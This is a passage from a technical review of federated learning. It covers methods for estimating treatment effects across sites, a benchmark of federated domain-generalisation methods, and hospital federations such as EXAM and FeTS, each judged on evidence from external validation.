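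FACE requires every site to record the same covariates. Han, Shen and Zubizarreta (2023) relax this requirement in *Multiply Robust Federated Estimation of Targeted Average Treatment Effects*, where the target may lack some of the sources' covariates. Each source first fits an outcome model using all the covariates it has recorded. It then fits a second model that predicts the first model's output from the shared covariates only. The estimate uses the average of these predictions over the target's patients. A site may also try several outcome and propensity models and weight them by how well they predict held-out records. Only one of these candidates has to be correct, provided that either the density ratio or the second model is also correct.

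In the simulation, the sources recorded four covariates and the target recorded two. Using only the shared covariates made every source so biased that almost all the weight went to the target, and the error was 0.134, barely below the 0.136 from using the target's data alone. The new method halved the error to 0.067. However, the two missing covariates had no influence on treatment or outcome at the simulated target. The method assumes that the target has recorded every covariate that both changes the treatment's effect and is distributed differently across sites. If frailty were such a covariate and the target had not recorded it, the method could not correct the resulting bias.

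In a separate test where all sites had the same covariates and correct models, an inverse-variance meta-analysis had an error of 0.044, compared with 0.063 for the new method. As in the survival simulation, protecting against biased sites reduced accuracy when no site was biased.

### Modelling the outcome shift instead of excluding the site

Li and Duan (2024), in *Efficient collaborative learning of the average treatment effect under data sharing constraints*, criticise FACE for borrowing only from sites whose outcome relation matches the target's. They say such adaptive methods make it hard to construct reliable confidence intervals and can perform poorly in small samples. They also call FACE inefficient, meaning its variance is not the lowest possible. Han and colleagues expect it to achieve this minimum when all sources are compatible with the target, so the disagreement matters most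 when some sources are incompatible.

Li and Duan's method, ECO-ATE, keeps such sites and models how their outcomes differ. It assumes that a source's outcome distribution equals the target's multiplied by a function of known form with unknown parameters, such as exp(βy), and then rescaled. For a yes/no outcome, this multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Suppose old patients have a 30% risk at the source and 20% at the target. The factor is 1.71, so a 5% risk for young patients at the target implies an 8.3% risk for those at the source. If the source's young patients actually have a 5% risk, as at hospital B in the earlier example, the function needs a separate term for age. ECO-ATE can therefore use sites that FACE would discard, but a wrong function could reintroduce their bias. It also takes two rounds of communication.

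### Effects that differ between patients

An average effect can hide that a treatment helps some patients and harms others. *A New Targeted-Federated Learning Framework for Estimating Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* uses a regression model in which the effect may depend on characteristics such as sex. To decide which sites to exclude, it uses resampling instead of FACE's penalty. The target and each source draw about 250 random samples with replacement from their own records and repeat the analysis on each sample. A source gets a weight proportional to its size if the 95% interval for the difference between its estimates and the target's contains zero, and no weight otherwise. In simulations, this test worked well when biased sources differed greatly from the target, but it often missed mild differences, and some intervals were then too narrow.

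The researchers used the method to compare bone repair with hip replacement in 1,830 Black Medicare patients aged 65 or over with a hip fracture. A bad outcome meant dying within a year or spending fewer than ten days at home. The target was the 464 patients from 2017, and the sources were seven yearly cohorts from 2010 to 2016. Repair led to more bad outcomes than replacement among patients without earlier dementia, and the difference depended on sex. The 2017 data alone also showed both results, but adding the earlier cohorts narrowed the intervals and revealed a significant link between earlier dementia and poor recovery.

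The test kept all seven earlier cohorts, but each had only 137 to 219 patients, so the test could easily have missed a real change in surgery or aftercare between 2010 and 2017.

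## A benchmark for targets that no silo has seen

If a hospital adopts a federation's model after training, its outcomes, inputs and label proportions are not available during training. Agnostic federated learning covers this case only if the hospital's patients are a mixture of those at the silos. Federated domain generalisation does not require this. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital's scanner or one style of drawing, and the aim is a low average or worst-case loss on domains not used in training. Because no relationship between the target and the silos is assumed, no method comes with a guarantee and the evidence has to be experimental. *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (Bai, Bagchi and Inouye, 2023) compared 14 methods on seven datasets, with FedAvg as the baseline.

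### Seven datasets and 100 simulated silos

The last column of the table shows how much shift there is to overcome. Bai and colleagues trained an ordinary model on pooled data twice, once without any target data and once with 80% of it, and tested both on the remaining 20%. The column gives the first score divided by the second.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Score ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
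| FEMNIST | Recognise handwritten characters | Writers | 1.00 |
| PACS | Recognise objects in pictures | Styles | 0.96 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in lymph-node tissue | Hospitals | 0.97 |
| iWildCam | Identify animal species | Camera locations | 0.45 |
| CelebA | Classify hair colour in portraits | Gender | 0.66 |
| CivilComments | Detect malicious online comments | Demographic groups | 0.98 |
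| Py150 | Complete computer code | Code authors | 0.97 |

Only iWildCam and CelebA leave much room for improvement by this measure. CelebA and CivilComments are special cases because their targets are groups that the silos already contain, so the mixture assumption of agnostic federated learning holds for both.

A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how the benchmark divides domains among silos. Suppose five domains have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 records and there are two silos. At λ = 0, one silo gets the first four domains and the other gets the fifth, so each has 100 records. At λ = 1, each silo gets half of every domain. For values in between, a silo's share of each domain is λ times its share at λ = 1 plus (1 − λ) times its share at λ = 0. At λ = 0.1, the first silo has 95% of the records from the first four domains and 5 of the fifth domain's 100 records.

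The main tests use 100 silos, often far more than the number of domains. On PACS, the silos train on cartoons and sketches, and the target is photographs. At λ = 0, each silo has about 50 pictures, either all cartoons or all sketches. The data from the three training hospitals in Camelyon17 is also split into 100 silos. A real federation of hospitals would have fewer and larger silos.

### How the methods work and what they disclose

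FedDG gives a silo's images the look of other silos' images. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Amplitudes mostly reflect contrast and colour, and phases mostly determine outlines. The method works as follows:

1. The silos share the amplitudes of their images.
2. A silo blends the amplitudes of one of its own images with those of another silo's image, keeps its own phases, and transforms the result back into an image.
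3. It trains the model so that what it learns from the original images also works on the altered ones.

A two-pixel image with values 10 and 2 has amplitudes 12 (the sum) and 8 (the difference). Its phase is the fact that the left pixel is brighter. Another silo's image has values 5 and 9, so its amplitudes are 14 and 4. Combining these amplitudes with the first image's phase gives 9 and 5. The left pixel is still brighter, but the overall brightness and contrast now come from the other silo.

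The recipient of the amplitudes 14 and 4 can work out that the other image's pixels are 5 and 9, but not which comes first. Full-size images have far more unknown phases, so reconstruction is much harder, but each amplitude spectrum still describes one patient's image. *Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization* (2026) notes that FedDG exchanges no raw images, but Bai and colleagues still consider sharing the spectra a violation of the privacy protocol.

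*FedBN* (2021) takes the opposite approach and shares less than FedAvg. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. FedBN leaves these layers out of the averaging, so each silo keeps its own. Suppose brightness has a mean of 100 at silo A and 140 at silo B, with a standard deviation of 20 at both. A spot with brightness 130 at A and a similar spot with brightness 170 at B both become 1.5 under local normalisation. With the averaged mean of 120, they become 0.5 and 2.5, and the rest of the network has to compensate for the difference.

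A new site has no normalisation layers of its own. If its mean brightness is 180, the same kind of spot has a brightness of 210 there, which the averaged layers turn into 4.5. The site could compute a mean from its own unlabelled images and get 1.5, but then the target is no longer unknown. Normalising with that mean would also remove part of the signal if the site's images are brighter because its patients have more disease.

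Invariance penalties discourage a model from using features whose link to the outcome varies between domains. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray indicates the right diagnosis in 80% of cases at both silos, A and B. The type of scanner indicates it in 95% of cases at A and 85% at B, perhaps because doctors use portable scanners for the sickest patients. If we code the two diagnoses as 1 and −1, the best prediction from the shadow is ±0.6 at both silos. The best prediction from the scanner type is ±0.9 at A, ±0.7 at B and ±0.8 for the pooled data. Ordinary training produces a model that relies on the scanner type, because its average squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.64 for the shadow.

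Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty for each domain, equal to the squared slope of its loss when we scale all predictions up or down. The slopes are zero for the shadow. For the scanner they are −0.16 at A, where larger predictions would lower the loss, and 0.16 at B, where smaller ones would. The scanner's penalties add up to 0.051, so a model that can use only one of the two features switches to the shadow once the weight on the penalty exceeds about 6. The shadow is the better choice if the scanner indicates the right diagnosis in only 40% of cases at the target.

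The penalty does little in a federation where each silo has one domain. Silo A can bring its own slope to zero by predicting ±0.9 from the scanner, and it will do so after many local steps. Bai and colleagues adapted IRM and five other methods by running them inside each silo, and all six become plain averaging when a silo has a single domain. Two of the other five, MMD and CORAL, make feature statistics similar across domains. When run inside each silo, these methods disclose only the model updates, but comparing domains at different silos requires sharing more. FedAlign, for example, shares the means and variances of features, according to *FedUDG* (Ren, Gan and Yu, 2026).

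FedDG-GA, also called FedGA, changes the aggregation weights instead, and despite its name it exchanges no amplitudes. Each silo measures how much its loss rises when the averaged model replaces its own locally trained one. This rise is called the generalisation gap, and silos with larger gaps get more weight in the next round. Suppose three equally weighted silos have gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the largest permitted change is 0.05. The third silo's weight rises from 0.333 to 0.383, and the other two fall to 0.308. Noise in a silo's outcomes raises both losses, so it largely cancels in the gap, as it does when minimising the largest excess loss. The server has to receive each silo's gap separately. Also, even when the gaps are equal across silos, the gap can be large at a target unlike all of them.

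The benchmark includes four methods designed for this task: FedDG, FedADG, FedSR and FedGMA. FedADG trains a generator and a discriminator against each other at every silo. FedSR penalises complicated features. In FedGMA, the server gives less weight to parameter changes when the silos disagree on their direction. The benchmark does not include FedBN or FedDG-GA.

### Results with 100 silos

The table gives scores on the target in per cent at λ = 0, averaged over three runs. They are macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for the other datasets. The accuracy for CelebA and CivilComments is probably that of the worst-served group, because several scores are below the 50% that guessing would achieve. "Specialised" means the best of FedDG, FedADG, FedSR and FedGMA.

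| | Pooled training | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | Agnostic | Specialised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 85.4 | 83.4 | 85.8 | 58.4 | 85.6 |
| PACS | 94.3 | 95.4 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 94.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 90.3 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 92.6 |
| iWildCam | 34.3 | 19.6 | 17.8 | 3.4 | 16.7 |
| CelebA | 76.9 | 44.6 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 60.0 |
| CivilComments | 54.1 | 32.5 | 33.2 | 43.5 | 31.9 |
| Py150 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 61.7 | 46.7 | 60.0 |

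The specialised methods beat FedAvg on only two datasets. One is FEMNIST, which has no measurable shift between training and target writers. The other is CelebA, where agnostic federated learning and SCAFFOLD did far better still. (The paper's text credits FedDG with a higher accuracy than FedAvg on PACS at λ = 0, but its own figures are 94.3% and 95.4%, and both vary by about two points between runs.)

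Agnostic federated learning was the best method on CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets that satisfy its assumption. It trailed FedAvg on every other dataset and nearly failed on iWildCam. There, each of the 243 cameras is a domain, and a few difficult or badly lit ones may have taken most of the weight, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

On iWildCam, none of the better methods made up for the loss from dividing the data. FedAvg scored 34.3 on pooled data, 29.8 when the data was divided evenly among silos, and 19.6 when the silos held separate cameras. Fish, which aligns gradients between domains, had the best score on pooled data, 35.4, but scored only 18.3 when the data was divided evenly.

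The methods that compare domains did better when each silo had some data from several domains. At λ = 0.1, CORAL reached 78.2% on CelebA, compared with 51.7% for FedAvg, and MMD reached 61.3% on CivilComments, compared with 34.7% for FedAvg. But the largest lead over FedAvg was 1 point on iWildCam and 0.3 points on Camelyon17 and Py150, and no method beat FedAvg on PACS.

FedDG did surprisingly badly on Camelyon17, reaching 86.9% against FedAvg's 94.8%, and each round took about 19 times as long. Sharing amplitudes should help with the differences between the hospitals' images, which *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes as slight colour variations from differences in staining. In *FedDAG* (2025), by contrast, FedDG improved generalisation on this dataset, and FedDG-GA raised the score by 3.1% over the baseline. Both studies used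 the standard benchmark data, so the division into silos or the tuning may account for the disagreement. Bai and colleagues tried eight settings per method, which is few for a method that has dozens, such as FedADG. They also tested on only one target hospital. *FedStain* (2026) uses each of the five hospitals as the target in turn, which is a better way to rank methods.

### The number of silos and the validation data

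With fewer silos, the specialised methods compare better. Bai and colleagues varied the number of silos on PACS, with 50 rounds and one local pass per round. FedAvg and FedDG were almost unaffected. The methods adapted from pooled training lost a lot of accuracy beyond about 10 silos, and FedADG and FedSR failed beyond about 20. The table above therefore understates how well these methods would do in a federation of five or ten hospitals. The total amount of data stayed the same, so adding silos also made them smaller, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

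More communication did not always help either. With total computation fixed, accuracy on unseen PACS pictures was highest with only about 10 communication rounds. Drift between rounds may keep the model from fitting the training styles too closely.

The choice of validation data matters because it is used to tune each method's settings and decide when to stop training. In the X-ray example, validation on records from A and B favours predicting from the scanner, which is right in 90% of cases on average, over predicting from the shadow, which is right in 80%. Validation at a third hospital where the scanner is right in 40% of cases reverses the ranking. Bai and colleagues therefore kept one or more domains out of training for validation, such as art paintings in PACS and 32 cameras in iWildCam. Validating on these held-out domains usually gave a better model than validating on the training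 domains, though it made no difference on FEMNIST.

To do this, a federation has to leave a silo out of training. When there are only two or three training domains, Bai and colleagues suggest validating on those domains instead. Later papers use other rules, and a gain under one rule might not appear under another. Ren and colleagues pick the model that does best on validation data from the labelled training silos, while Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDAP*, average the accuracy over the last five rounds.

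### Prototypes, prompts and unlabelled silos

Studies of three methods from 2026 report clear gains over FedAvg on unseen styles. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over using each style in turn as the target. The networks, classes and silos differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Dataset | FedAvg | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedDAP | DomainNet, 10 classes | 43.9 | 49.5 |
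| FedDAP | Office-10 | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| FaST-PT | PACS | 78.5 | 98.2 |
| FaST-PT | DomainNet, 10 classes | 72.2 | 89.2 |
| FedUDG | PACS, plus unlabelled DomainNet | 82.2 | 86.6 |

FedDAP uses prototypes, each of which is the average of a network's internal features over all of a silo's images in one class. Each silo sends its prototypes with a label for its domain, and the server combines those from the same domain, giving more weight to prototypes that resemble the others. During local training, a silo pulls the features of a sketched dog towards the prototype for sketched dogs. It also pulls them towards the prototypes for dogs in other styles and away from those for other classes in those styles.

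Sharing class prototypes discloses which classes a silo has and the average features of each. If a hospital has only one patient with a rare disease, the prototype for that disease is that patient's feature vector. Someone must also decide which silos share a domain, which is easy for sketches and photographs but harder for hospitals.

Most of the evidence for FedDAP concerns domains included in training. On those domains, it gained 15.1 points over FedAvg on Office-10, but on unseen domains it gained 5.4. The next-best method, FedPLVM, gained 4.3 points on the same unseen domains. FedDG-GA gained less than 1 point on either dataset.

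*Multi-Modal Style Transfer-based Prompt Tuning for Efficient Federated Domain Generalization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents FaST-PT, a method that starts from CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on captioned images. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning leaves the network unchanged and trains a few vectors that replace the words around the class name, so each silo uploads about 5,000 numbers per round instead of 305 million. FaST-PT also uses text to imitate other styles. To imitate a sketch, for example, it shifts a photograph's features in the direction from CLIP's text features for "photo" to those for "sketch". The silos share their prompts and a description of their style.

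Most of the gain of almost 20 points on PACS comes from simpler prompt tuning. PromptFL, which only averages the silos' prompts, already reached 92.7%. Chen and colleagues say all methods used the same network, but they also describe FedAvg as training from scratch. Their figures for FedDG-GA on PACS nearly match those that Ren and colleagues obtained with a much smaller network, but are listed under different styles. The baselines may therefore not be comparable.

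CLIP's pretraining data probably also included sketches and cartoons, so a target style missing from every silo is probably not new to the model. Adding a description of the target style to FaST-PT raised its accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. A fair test should include CLIP without any federated training, which Chen and colleagues leave out. Ma, Cheng and Xu (2026), in *Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning*, tested a smaller version of CLIP this way on ten DomainNet classes and got 87.7%. When each silo had all its images but uneven labels, PromptFL reached 87.0% and two other federated methods only 60% and 67%, even though training included every style. FaST-PT's 89.2% may thus be a small improvement on CLIP without federated training, although the two studies may have chosen different classes.

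FedUDG addresses federations in which only some silos have labels. The labelled silos train a classifier and a set of anchors, one reference direction in feature space for each class. The server keeps a slowly changing average of the model, called the teacher. At an unlabelled silo, training proceeds as follows:

1. The teacher classifies two lightly altered versions of an image and compares one of them with the anchors as well.
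2. If all three predictions name the same class with at least 80% confidence and are similar overall, the silo uses their combination as a provisional label.
3. The silo trains its model to give this label to a heavily altered version of the image.
4. For every image, including those without a provisional label, it trains the model to keep its features stable under such changes.

The server gives the unlabelled silos at most half the total weight and updates the anchors using only the labelled silos. All silos send model parameters but no separate statistics about their data.

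Unlabelled silos account for 3.4 of the 4.4 points that FedUDG gained over FedAvg. But these silos had all six DomainNet styles, including sketches, paintings and real photographs, so when PACS sketches were the target, the federation was training on other, unlabelled sketches. In tests where the unlabelled silos had the same styles as the labelled ones, FedUDG ranged from 0.2 points behind the best competing method to 1.5 points ahead, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 points ahead in the tests with extra styles. Unlabelled silos seem to help mainly when they contain data that resembles the target.

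Ren and colleagues also tested FedUDG with differential privacy for each image. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 56.7% even at ε = 16.9, which is a weak guarantee, and to 24.5% at ε = 5.7. Random guessing among seven classes would give about 14%. They note that other methods in this field typically rely on keeping data local or withstanding particular attacks, so there are few comparable figures.

### From drawing styles to cameras and hospitals

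None of the three newer methods has reported results on iWildCam, Camelyon17 or Py150, so their gains have so far been shown only on everyday objects in different styles or photo collections. Success on PACS is a poor guide to performance on the harder datasets. FedPALS also outperformed FedAvg on PACS but not on iWildCam. The evidence is more encouraging in medical imaging. In addition to the Camelyon17 results, *FedDAG* reports a 4.3% improvement over its baseline on a second medical dataset, where the differences between domains are less distinct.

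Invariance may be the wrong goal for wildlife cameras. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that the features that predict 182 species need not be the same at every location. Dense foliage might help to identify an animal at forest cameras but not in a desert, so a penalty that enforces the same relation between features and species everywhere would discard useful information.

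Labelled pictures from the target cameras would help far more than any of the 14 methods did. When Bai and colleagues added 80% of those cameras' pictures to the pooled training data, the score on the remaining pictures more than doubled.

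## Hospital federations tested on outside patients

Hospitals can test a federated model internally or externally. In an internal test, each participating hospital holds back some of its own records, often 20%, and scores the finished model on them. In an external test, a hospital that took no part in training scores the model on its own patients. An internal test estimates how well the model will work on the participants' future patients if nothing changes. It is weak evidence of how the model will perform at a new site, because the held-back patients had the same scanners, laboratories and doctors as the patients used for training.

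Internal test records may also have influenced the model indirectly. In *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* (2026), a simulation with data from four centres, the researchers used internal validation scores to choose the type of model, so they treat those scores as part of development and separate them from the results on an external cohort. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026), only 18.8% of the reviewed studies included an external test, and those typically found lower scores on the outside data.

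### EXAM: oxygen needs of COVID-19 patients

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes EXAM, a model that 20 institutions on four continents trained on 16,148 cases. EXAM predicts how much oxygen support an emergency patient will need 24 and 72 hours after arrival. The outcome is 0 for a patient who breathes room air, 0.25 for low-flow oxygen, 0.5 for high-flow oxygen or non-invasive ventilation, 0.75 for a mechanical ventilator and 1 for death.

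An image network, pretrained on other chest X-rays, turns the patient's X-ray into 512 numbers. A second network combines them with age, vital signs and laboratory values. The sites trained only the second network because the image network's batch normalisation layers worked poorly when the sites' data differed. They used FedAvg for 200 rounds, with one pass over the local data per round. The server kept the model with the best average score on the sites' validation records.

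The table gives the average AUC. For a yes/no outcome, the AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Dayan and colleagues averaged the AUC over three outcomes: at least low-flow oxygen, at least high-flow oxygen, and a ventilator or death.

| | Models trained at one site | EXAM |
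| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours, site's own test patients | 0.795 | 0.920 |
| 24 hours, test patients across sites | 0.667 | 0.920 |
| 72 hours, site's own test patients | 0.760 | 0.899 |
| 72 hours, test patients across sites | 0.669 | 0.899 |

Dayan and colleagues describe the rise from 0.667 to 0.920 as a 38% improvement in generalisability, but this compares an external test with an internal one. A model trained in Tokyo had no training data from São Paulo, whereas EXAM was trained on data from every site where it was tested.

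The gain on a site's own patients is a fairer comparison, but some of the test sets were very small. The supplement to Dayan and colleagues' paper lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per site, so the smallest site tested on about five patients. Another site, with 99 cases in total, had only two severe cases in its test set. The gain was statistically significant across sites, but the average gain depends partly on results from very few patients.

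For the external test, three Massachusetts hospitals ran EXAM without retraining it. The average AUC was 0.944 at 24 hours and 0.924 at 72 hours, slightly above the averages at the training sites. At the largest of the three, EXAM identified 92.9% of the patients who needed a ventilator or died within 72 hours, and correctly classified 88.0% of the others. Dayan and colleagues show two patients the model missed there. If it missed no others, it identified 26 of 28 patients, and the true rate could plausibly be between 77% and 98%.

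These hospitals were fairly close to the training data. They shared an ethics board with five training hospitals in the Boston area, and all the sites scaled their laboratory values and vital signs using averages from that Boston group. Dayan and colleagues say the three hospitals' patients differed from those at the training sites. Even so, the test shows that EXAM worked at nearby hospitals, and is much weaker evidence about how it would do at a hospital in a new country. Dayan and colleagues also report no score for a Boston-only model at the three hospitals, so we can't tell how much the other countries' data helped there.

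The sites sent their updates over encrypted connections. In a separate experiment, they shared only the largest 25% of parameter changes and got similar accuracy. Dayan and colleagues call this a differential privacy technique, but without added noise it does not meet the definition given earlier.

### FeTS: outlining brain tumours

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) initiative trained a model to outline glioblastomas on MRI scans. Glioblastomas are the most common malignant tumours that start in the brain. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022) reports on 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Six of the sites, with 590 patients, took no part in training.

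The sites started with a public model based on 231 patients and improved it with FedAvg, making one pass over their data per round. They stopped after 73 rounds, having seen no meaningful change since round 42. The server combined the updates inside protected hardware that kept them confidential, but the researchers added no noise to limit what the finished model could reveal.

They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their areas. If the model marks 80 units, the expert marks 100 and 72 of those overlap, the score is (2 × 72)/(80 + 100) = 0.8.

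| Region | Starting model's score at participating sites | Gain at participating sites | Gain at outside sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

The gains are relative to the starting model, so a 27% gain on 0.63 gives about 0.80. They show that training on thousands of patients is better than training on 231. The smaller gains at outside sites don't necessarily mean that the final model was worse there, because the starting model may have been better. The researchers picked outside sites that expected to join late, not a random sample, and 362 of the 590 patients came from a single clinical trial, though it ran at many hospitals.

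The final model did about as well on outside patients as a preliminary federated model trained on 2,471 patients, less than half as many, so more data stopped helping at some point. The researchers also asked the four largest sites to each improve the public model on their own data, then averaged the four models' predictions. On 154 outside cases, this average did not differ significantly from the federated model. A single exchange of finished models may have been enough here, although the four sites were specialist cancer centres and began with a model trained on data from 16 sites. Because this comparison combines the four sites' models instead of testing each alone, it can't show whether even large sites benefit from collaboration, as the researchers conclude they do.

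One participating site had 46 patients with badly drawn outlines. The researchers noticed this only after training, when they looked for sites where the model scored unusually low. The shared model kept improving despite these errors, probably because the site was small, but nobody knows how much better it would have been without them.

### Where tumour models failed

In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) used the FeTS network to test 41 tumour models on data from 2,625 patients at 32 institutions. The developers had trained these models on pooled public data, so only the testing was federated. Twenty-four of the institutions had contributed no data to the training set.

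The best model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most institutions, whereas two experts' outlines of the same tumour typically have a Dice score of about 0.83. But every leading model did worse at certain institutions, mostly on the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. Scores varied much more between institutions than between the leading models at the same institution, so choosing a better model would not have solved the problem. Some failures occurred at institutions that had supplied training data.

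Zenk and colleagues looked at the worst cases they could access and found three common errors:

- The model marked bright areas caused by another disease as swelling around the tumour.
- It missed small enhancing spots that were separate from the main tumour.
- It marked seemingly random areas near the enhancing tumour as dead tissue.

The expert's outline had major errors, such as being empty or marking blood as tumour, for 125 of the 1,201 patients whose outlines the organisers could inspect. The organisers excluded these cases, which did not change the results significantly. They could not inspect the outlines at the other 16 institutions, so a low score there could come from an error in either the model or the outline. Low agreement with a good model can help to find such errors. The fifth of cases with the lowest agreement contained 54% of the major errors.

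Only one of the 41 models was designed to handle shifts between institutions. It recalculated its batch normalisation statistics on the test images and came ninth. In a separate part of the competition, seven teams tried to improve on FedAvg in a simulated federation and were ranked on both accuracy and speed. The winning team trained only at the six largest sites. That may suit a competition with a time limit, but it would be risky if the target resembled one of the small sites.

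### Colorectal cancer in Denmark and Norway

*Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer* (Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues, 2026) compares a federated model with one model per country. The models are logistic regressions that predict death within a year of surgery from Danish and Norwegian registry data. The table gives the AUC with its confidence interval.

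| Model | Danish test patients | Norwegian test patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federated | 0.805 (0.789–0.822) | 0.791 (0.763–0.816) |
| Danish only | 0.806 (0.789–0.823) | 0.791 (0.764–0.815) |
| Norwegian only | 0.784 (0.766–0.801) | 0.802 (0.777–0.827) |

The federated model did no better than either country's own model on that country's patients. It matched Denmark's model and scored 0.011 lower than Norway's, a difference that could be due to chance. It was clearly ahead in only one comparison, scoring 0.805 on Danish patients against 0.784 for the Norwegian model. A Danish hospital would have no reason to use the Norwegian model, since it could use the Danish one.

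The federated and Danish models are probably so similar because Denmark supplied most of the training data. The Danish confidence intervals are about 60% as wide as the Norwegian ones, which suggests roughly two and a half times as many deaths in the Danish test set. If the training data had the same proportions, Denmark would have supplied about 70% of it.

Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federated learning improved generalisability because the federated model's two scores were closest together, with a gap of 0.014, compared with 0.015 for the Danish model and 0.018 for the Norwegian one. The differences between these gaps are tiny compared with the confidence intervals. A small gap is also not valuable in itself, since a model that guessed at random would have a gap of zero. A second measure, based on precision and recall, gave wider gaps but the same ranking. In each country, the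 local model did best and the federated model came second.

A compromise of this kind might help in a third country when it is unclear whether that country resembles Denmark or Norway. However, the study includes no third country, and Wiqvist and colleagues name the lack of external validation as a key limitation.

### Small hospitals and rare cancers

How much a hospital gains from joining a federation depends on how much it could have learnt from its own records. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, trained three kinds of model on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Compared with each hospital's own model, federated training raised the AUC by an average of 0.002 for logistic regression, 0.053 for a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and 0.060 for a neural network. Logistic regression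 has few parameters, so most of these hospitals could probably fit it well alone, as Denmark and Norway could.

The clear gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The hospital with 86 patients gained 0.37 with the random forest, but the confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.63 because only about 17 patients were left for testing. For most hospitals, the interval included zero. At one hospital, the federated neural network was 0.088 worse than the local one (interval 0.027 to 0.153). Boutros also warns of unexpected imbalances in accuracy, and these results are a reason for each hospital to compare the shared model with its own before switching.

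The random forest needed only one round of training. Each hospital grew a share of 550 trees in proportion to its number of patients, and the server combined them. The smallest hospital grew only about three trees, so the model that helped it came almost entirely from other hospitals' data. But all the tests used held-back patients from the participating hospitals. Wichmann and colleagues also did little tuning, so better local models might have narrowed the gap.

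Even a large hospital may have too few patients with a rare disease to train a model on its own data. Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026), in *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, studied 1,428 patients with anal cancer from 14 centres in Europe and Australia. They trained models on 13 centres and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this until each centre had been the test site. They then tested the final models on 277 patients at two further centres.

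The table gives the c-index, a version of the AUC for survival data. It is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first.

| Outcome | Federated, centre left out | Federated, two outside centres | One centre's model, two outside centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall survival | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Local control of the tumour | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
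| No distant metastases | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

This is better evidence about performance at new sites than EXAM's three neighbouring hospitals, because leaving out each centre in turn gives 14 tests instead of one. The higher scores at the two outside centres may be partly due to chance, since only 30 to 44 patients there had each event. The single-centre model is also a weak comparison, because it used the same long list of predictors as the federated model but was trained on only 210 patients.

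Theophanous and colleagues also compared predicted with actual survival rates. The AUC and c-index don't measure this agreement because they depend only on the order of the predicted risks, so doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged. Agreement was generally good at the outside centres, but across all centres it was weaker for overall survival than for local control.

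The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to choose favourable results afterwards. However, the patients were treated between 2004 and 2022, and this study, like the others described here, used existing records. These studies therefore do not show whether doctors make better decisions when they use a federated model. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (2026) lists practical problems that hospitals must still solve before routine use, including deciding who approves model updates and who responds when performance drops.

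### Why hospitals' data differ and what harmonisation can fix

Some differences come from measurement. The FeTS sites used MRI scanners from five manufacturers, with magnetic fields from 1 to 3 tesla. Laboratories may also use different units, which creates an outcome shift in the recorded numbers. A creatinine level of 1.8 milligrams per decilitre is 159 micromoles per litre, so a model trained on the first unit would classify almost everyone at a hospital using the second as gravely ill.

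Harmonisation means converting the data to a common form before training, and it can remove many of these differences. In the FeTS study, each site did this with the same software:

1. It converted the scans to one file format and removed information that identified the patient.
2. It aligned each brain to a standard atlas with a resolution of one millimetre.
3. It removed the skull and other tissue from the image.
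4. Existing models drew a first outline of the tumour, and a specialist corrected it according to a written protocol.

In a survey after the study, 96% of the sites called the documentation for this work essential. The last step may make the results look better than they are, because the experts started their outlines from predictions by models trained on the same public collection as the starting model.

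The Danish–Norwegian study used the OMOP common data model, a standard set of tables and codes, for patient records. Theophanous and colleagues wrote a data dictionary that defined every variable. They left out HIV and HPV status because many centres did not record them consistently. Requiring common definitions can therefore exclude useful predictors, and a missing predictor can cause an outcome shift, as unrecorded frailty did in the earlier example.

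EXAM's sites, by contrast, did not carefully harmonise their data beforehand, and where a site had never recorded a variable, they filled in the average from the Boston hospitals. EXAM still worked, which suggests that a federation can tolerate some inconsistent or missing data, at least with common inputs such as age and oxygen levels.

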